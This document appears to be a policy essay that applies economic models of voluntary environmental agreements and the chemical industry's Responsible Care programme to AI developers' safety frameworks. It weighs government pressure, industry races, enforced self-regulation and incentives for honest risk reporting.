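The December deadlines would be easier to use in such a case than a vague promise, because a company either has or has not hired an external auditor by 31 December. If one of the six told customers that an independent auditor had examined its controls when none had, the FTC would have a clear false statement to challenge. A company that openly admitted missing the deadline would not be deceiving anyone, and the Accord itself provides no penalty.

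## Does government pressure strengthen or weaken voluntary commitments?

Companies often restrain themselves in the hope of avoiding regulation. Economists have modelled this behaviour since the 1990s, mostly for polluting factories. Their work suggests that the threat of regulation strengthens voluntary commitments if companies can avoid regulation by keeping their commitments, and weakens them if the government is likely to regulate anyway.

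### What a threat is worth

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator and a polluter negotiating under the threat of legislation. With a single polluter, there is always some agreement that both sides prefer to waiting for the legislature. The polluter generally accepts a larger cut in pollution when legislation is more likely. A weak threat can therefore produce an agreement that achieves little, hence the subtitle of the 1998 journal version, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements: Good or Bad News for Environmental Protection?*

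Segerson (1998), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*, writes a company's choice as a comparison of two expected payoffs. With slightly different letters from hers, the company acts voluntarily if

B_v + S − C_v − aL ≥ p(B_m − C_m − aL) + (1 − p)(B_0 − bL)

The left side is the payoff from acting voluntarily. The company earns B_v from sales and goodwill, receives any subsidy S, pays the cost C_v, and faces a loss L with probability a if something still goes wrong. The right side is the payoff from waiting. With probability p the government imposes a mandate, which brings the benefit B_m at the cost C_m. Otherwise the company takes no precautions, earns B_0, and faces the loss with the higher probability b.

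If a mandate is certain (p = 1), the company always acts first, because voluntary measures cost no more than compulsory ones and earn it some goodwill. If there is no threat of a mandate (p = 0), it acts only if extra sales and smaller accident losses cover the cost. Even without a threat, then, an AI developer may test its models because customers demand it or because an attack carried out with its model would be expensive.

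If benefits and losses are the same in every case and nobody pays a subsidy, the condition simplifies to C_v ≤ p × C_m. Suppose a mandate would cost a developer C_m = 100 and will be imposed with probability p = 0.4 unless the developer takes voluntary measures. Waiting has an expected cost of 40, so the developer accepts voluntary measures costing up to 40.

This assumes that the measures remove the threat completely. If the government intervenes against a developer that complies with probability q = 0.3, the developer pays for the measures and still faces an expected cost of 30. The most it would spend on the measures then falls to 100(p − q), or 10.

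| Chance of intervention if the developer does nothing (p) | Chance if it complies (q) | Most it will spend on voluntary measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

In the last row the government is most likely to intervene, yet the developer spends nothing because restraint would not protect it. If voluntary spending also counts towards the later mandate, the ceiling becomes 100(p − q)/(1 − q), or about 14 instead of 10 in the second row.

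The export-control order against Claude Fable 5 could have raised either p or q. Developers who believed the White House's account would conclude that refusing a request is dangerous, which raises p, while those who believed Anthropic's account would conclude that careful companies are at risk too, which raises q. OpenAI accepted a restricted launch for GPT-5.6 two weeks later, so it apparently thought cooperation would help.

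OpenAI cooperated with a government request about access and timing. A developer that wants to avoid intervention will spend money on whatever officials ask for, which may not be what its own safety framework requires or what would reduce the danger most.

### What the simple example leaves out

The example treats a voluntary measure as permanent. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) makes the same assumption in a more detailed model. Companies first choose how much pollution to cut. Consumers then decide whether to campaign for stricter rules, which takes money and effort, and finally the companies produce their goods. A voluntary cut can satisfy consumers enough that they don't campaign.

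In the 1998 version of their paper, Maxwell and colleagues note that a company can make a voluntary pollution cut binding by, for example, building it into its production technology. A safety framework is much easier to reverse, so a developer can promise restraint while legislators are interested and amend the promise once the legislators lose interest. Anthropic's rewrite of its RSP in February 2026 partly fits this pattern, since the change in federal policy was one of its reasons for dropping its pledge to pause.

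In this model, companies need not restrain themselves if campaigning is too hard, because nobody threatens them. If it is too easy, satisfying the public may cost so much that companies do not try. Secret rules make campaigning harder, because citizens have to learn what is happening before they can organise. The White House may have reduced the public's influence over developers by keeping its framework for reviewing models unpublished, even as it increased its own influence.

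Maxwell and colleagues also tested their theory on 17 toxic chemicals that the US government did not regulate at the time. Emissions of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. The economists used the share of people in each state who belonged to conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that states with a higher share had lower releases. They corrected for the possibility that pollution drives people to join such groups, but membership is still an indirect measure. Companies also had to start disclosing their releases publicly in 1987, which may have shamed some into cutting back.

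The example also treats p, the chance of a law, as fixed, but companies can lobby to lower it. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models that chance as depending on a contest between environmental and polluter lobbies. Even with this lobbying, the model produces a voluntary agreement that improves overall welfare and is more efficient than the pollution limit the legislature might have imposed. For AI developers, however, lobbying may sometimes be cheaper than compliance. They lobbied against the original version of New York's RAISE Act, for example, and the final version was much weaker.

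Finally, one developer may save money by relying on the restraint of others. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, examine a threat against a whole industry, where every company benefits if voluntary action succeeds, even those that contributed nothing. In the earlier version of the study, they found that some companies still have a reason to take part. The chemical industry is one test of how much such participation achieves.

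### Responsible Care: a promise without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

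The programme resembled AI safety frameworks in several ways. It told companies to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each one decide how much to reduce. Members assessed their own progress every year, and their chief executives signed the results. The association could expel a company, but as of 2000, when King and Lenox published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the best-known study of the programme, the association had not expelled any company for failing to meet the requirements.

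King and Lenox compared members with non-members to learn whether shared norms and peer pressure could make up for the lack of penalties. Companies chose whether to join, so if those with the hardest pollution problems joined to get help, a simple comparison would make the programme look worse than it was. King and Lenox therefore used two statistical models. In the simple comparison, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members, but in the model that adjusted for lasting differences between plants, membership had no statistically significant effect. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

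Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later criticised both results in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, because the adjusted model relied on the few plants that had changed membership status and some of the production data were unreliable. They studied 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. To separate the programme's effect from existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, they used conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. For instance, local pressure on a factory in New Jersey might lead its owner to join without directly changing pollution at the owner's factory in Louisiana.

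On average, the programme did not reduce plants' pollution per employee. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rose by 7 to 9% compared with similar non-members, enough to cancel about a year of the sector's usual progress. The estimates could be wrong if companies pass cleaner technology from one plant to another, although the researchers tested for this.

In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of Responsible Care replied that the industry had already replaced the programme's old codes with a modern management system, and that a new security programme included third-party verification. The negative results therefore apply to the version without outside checks, which is also the version closest to most AI frameworks.

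The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Chemical companies cut toxic releases when they faced a greater threat of regulation, but joining a programme without penalties did not make them cut more. The threat seems to have changed their behaviour more than their voluntary commitments did.

### How AI developers score

The closest counterpart for AI is a study of the 2023 White House commitments, in which companies scored 53% on average. Two later ratings cover safety frameworks more directly.

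In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from established practice in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 52%. Most companies did not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specify which capabilities would make them pause development.

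The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* took a broader approach. For the winter 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight developers from A to F, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five scored in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI systems that could threaten human survival. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, so its choice of questions may favour cautious companies, but it publishes the evidence behind the grades.

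Neither rating directly measures how often a developer breaks its framework. SaferAI scored the frameworks as written, and a company can fully comply with a weak one. The index includes some conduct but combines it with research, disclosure and policy positions. Both ratings also predate Anthropic's rewrite of the RSP and OpenAI's two pauses.

Evidence of breaches comes mainly from individual disputes over ambiguous wording, such as the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. No one can score compliance reliably until developers write commitments that outsiders can test.

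### Only a common rule can stop a race

OpenAI has called for mandatory national regulation, and Anthropic rewrote its RSP, arguing that some safeguards work only if the whole industry adopts them. To illustrate the problem, suppose there are two developers. Safeguards would cost each of them 30, and each developer without safeguards would add 20 to the expected losses of both, through accidents and public anger.

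If two competing developers both use safeguards, each loses 30. If both skip them, each loses 40. If only one skips them, it loses 20 and the other loses 50. Each developer loses 10 less by skipping, whatever its competitor does, so both skip and end up worse off than if both had used safeguards. A guaranteed penalty of just over 10 for skipping would make using safeguards the better choice for each developer and leave both better off. A voluntary agreement without a penalty would leave the incentive to skip unchanged.

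This explains why a company can sincerely support a law whose requirements it would not adopt alone. But a law solves the problem only for developers within its jurisdiction. Critics who helped delay Executive Order 14409 feared that it would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. A law can also be too weak to solve the problem. Under California's SB 53, a developer that promised little can still gain an advantage over a more careful competitor.

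Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September, though no law required either decision. The claim that no company will restrain itself alone is therefore also too strong. These companies had reputations to protect, and a serious accident could have harmed them far more than a delay. However, the delays known so far have lasted weeks or months, so they are weak evidence that a company would give up its lead for years.

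### Knowledge, speed and enforced self-regulation

The Trump administration would rather work with developers than regulate them, and there is a respectable economic case for this. Companies know their own products, and a voluntary programme lets them choose the cheapest way to reach a goal. Segerson notes that a mandate can never be cheaper than the best voluntary method, and costs more if officials prescribe the wrong process. Developers can also change direction quickly, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos.

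A developer that is free to tighten its own safety rules quickly can loosen them just as quickly. The government can mandate a result and leave the engineering to the company. It could make up for its own lack of knowledge by using federally funded research centres as assessors, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes.

In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed combining private knowledge with public power. Each company writes rules suited to its own operations, and a public agency approves them or sends them back as too weak. An internal compliance group monitors whether the company follows its rules and must tell the agency if management overrules the group. The agency audits that group, and breaking the company's own rules becomes a legal offence. The abstract lists early, partial versions in aviation, mining and pharmaceuticals.

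Ayres and Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), made the idea part of a wider strategy that combines persuasion with sanctions. A regulator starts with persuasion and, if the company keeps refusing, moves to warnings, fines and finally the loss of its licence. Holding severe penalties in reserve makes persuasion more effective. A chapter in *Regulatory Theory* stresses that the state keeps a central role in setting norms, monitoring and enforcement.

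| Scheme | Who writes the rules | Who approves them | Who checks | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braithwaite's proposal | The company | A public agency | An internal group that the agency audits | Punishment under the law |
| California's SB 53 | The company | Nobody outside it | No regular outside auditor | Up to $1 million |
| EU AI Act and its code | The company, within the code's requirements | No prior approval, but the AI Office receives the framework | The AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
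| White House Accord | The company | Nobody outside it | An internal team and an external auditor | None |
| Responsible Care before 2002 | The industry association, with targets set by each member | Nobody outside the industry | The company itself | Expulsion, unused by 2000 |

SB 53 makes a developer's promises enforceable but lacks the approval step, which would stop the developer from protecting itself with an undemanding framework. The Accord has more checking than SB 53 but no penalty. Europe comes closest to the full proposal.

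Approval has drawbacks too. Developers revise their frameworks often, and an agency with a small staff might take months to review each version. Companies would still know more than the officials reviewing their rules. Officials could also use approval to extract favours, which would bring back the worry about de facto licensing. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make this abuse harder.

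### Promises that keep laws away

Environmentalists have long suspected that companies take small voluntary steps to avoid being forced to take much larger ones. Maxwell and colleagues quote Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, as saying that some corporate changes were "specifically designed to preempt more stringent public policies". Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a researcher who drew the same conclusion about Responsible Care from the chemical industry's confidential documents. Tillipman sees a similar motive in developers' support for the executive order.

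Experiments suggest that companies can reduce demand for stricter regulation by adopting voluntary programmes. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments in which voters, activists and government officials were shown examples of voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. One of the researchers, writing for Stanford GSB (2019), argued that companies may exceed legal requirements to reduce support for tighter ones. An AI pledge with many well-known signatories could have the same effect, though people may react differently to a danger they understand less well than pollution.

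A voluntary programme can also hide the worst companies, an effect King and Lenox describe as a "smoke screen". Members look alike from outside, so the public finds it harder to put pressure on the bad ones. All six companies that signed the Accord can claim the same four layers of control, although one may have far better controls than another.

A defender can reply that preventing a law is sometimes good for everyone. In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, companies and consumers both do better when voluntary action replaces a costly political fight. But consumers in that model can see how much pollution companies have cut, and companies cannot undo the cut later. Neither condition holds for most AI safety promises.

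California, New York and the EU made safety frameworks compulsory after companies had invented them. The voluntary frameworks gave lawmakers a format to copy and probably made such laws easier to pass. They may also have made stricter laws seem unnecessary, since the legislatures of California and New York both originally approved a ban on dangerous releases, but neither state ended up with one.

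Federal schemes such as FedRAMP have become purchasing requirements, so companies that join a voluntary scheme to avoid mandatory rules may help create them.

### Do unpredictable orders punish honesty?

Anthropic's and Rasser's criticisms of the Fable 5 order also support the argument that government pressure can discourage candour. A developer that reports a dangerous capability gives officials a reason to act against it. If an intervention would mean a loss of 100, and an honest report raises the chance of one from 10% to 30%, the report increases the developer's expected loss by 20. The developer could avoid that increase by testing less thoroughly or describing the result more vaguely.

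An order that restricts only some developers harms them further because their customers may move to a competitor whose model is no safer. Predictable rules help because a developer can see which finding leads to which restriction, and it knows that its competitors will face the same restriction for the same finding.

The Fable 5 case supports this argument only in part. Amazon, not Anthropic, told officials about the bypass. The order may therefore have made developers more careful about who tests their models, or made outside testers hesitant to report what they find. Either reaction would reduce the number of people looking for flaws.

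Later events suggest otherwise. On 1 September, less than three months after the order, OpenAI publicly rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the highest risk rating in its framework. Fear of intervention did not prevent this, even though the wording of the threshold left room for a lower rating. Concealment is also risky for developers, because employees may report it and California punishes misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

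Officials can promise not to punish developers for what they report, but they must remain free to act on what they learn, or there would be little point in asking. American aviation has worked this way since the 1970s. Pilots send confidential reports to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly. The regulator can still ground an unsafe aircraft. An AI regulator could similarly restrict a model without fining the developer for the problem it disclosed.

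### Who is entitled to decide

The Pentagon and the America First Policy Institute argue that elected governments, not companies, should make decisions about national security. The argument applies well beyond weapons, because nobody voted for the executives who decide how much risk from a new model is acceptable, and people who never use the model may bear that risk. Even if a company kept its voluntary commitments perfectly, it would still be the one deciding how much risk to accept. Anthropic accepts part of this argument, since it wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models.

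An official who serves an elected president still has limited authority. Congress decides what powers agencies have, and courts decide whether officials have stayed within them. Alan Rozenshtein and Benjamin Wittes argued in Lawfare in March 2026 that Anthropic's fight with Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth mattered for the rule of law, whatever readers thought of the company. A secret request is particularly hard to defend on democratic grounds, because voters cannot judge a decision they don't know about.

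Elected governments can also disagree, as California and the president have over state AI laws. The democratic argument supports public control over developers, but it does not determine which government should have that control or how strict the rules should be.
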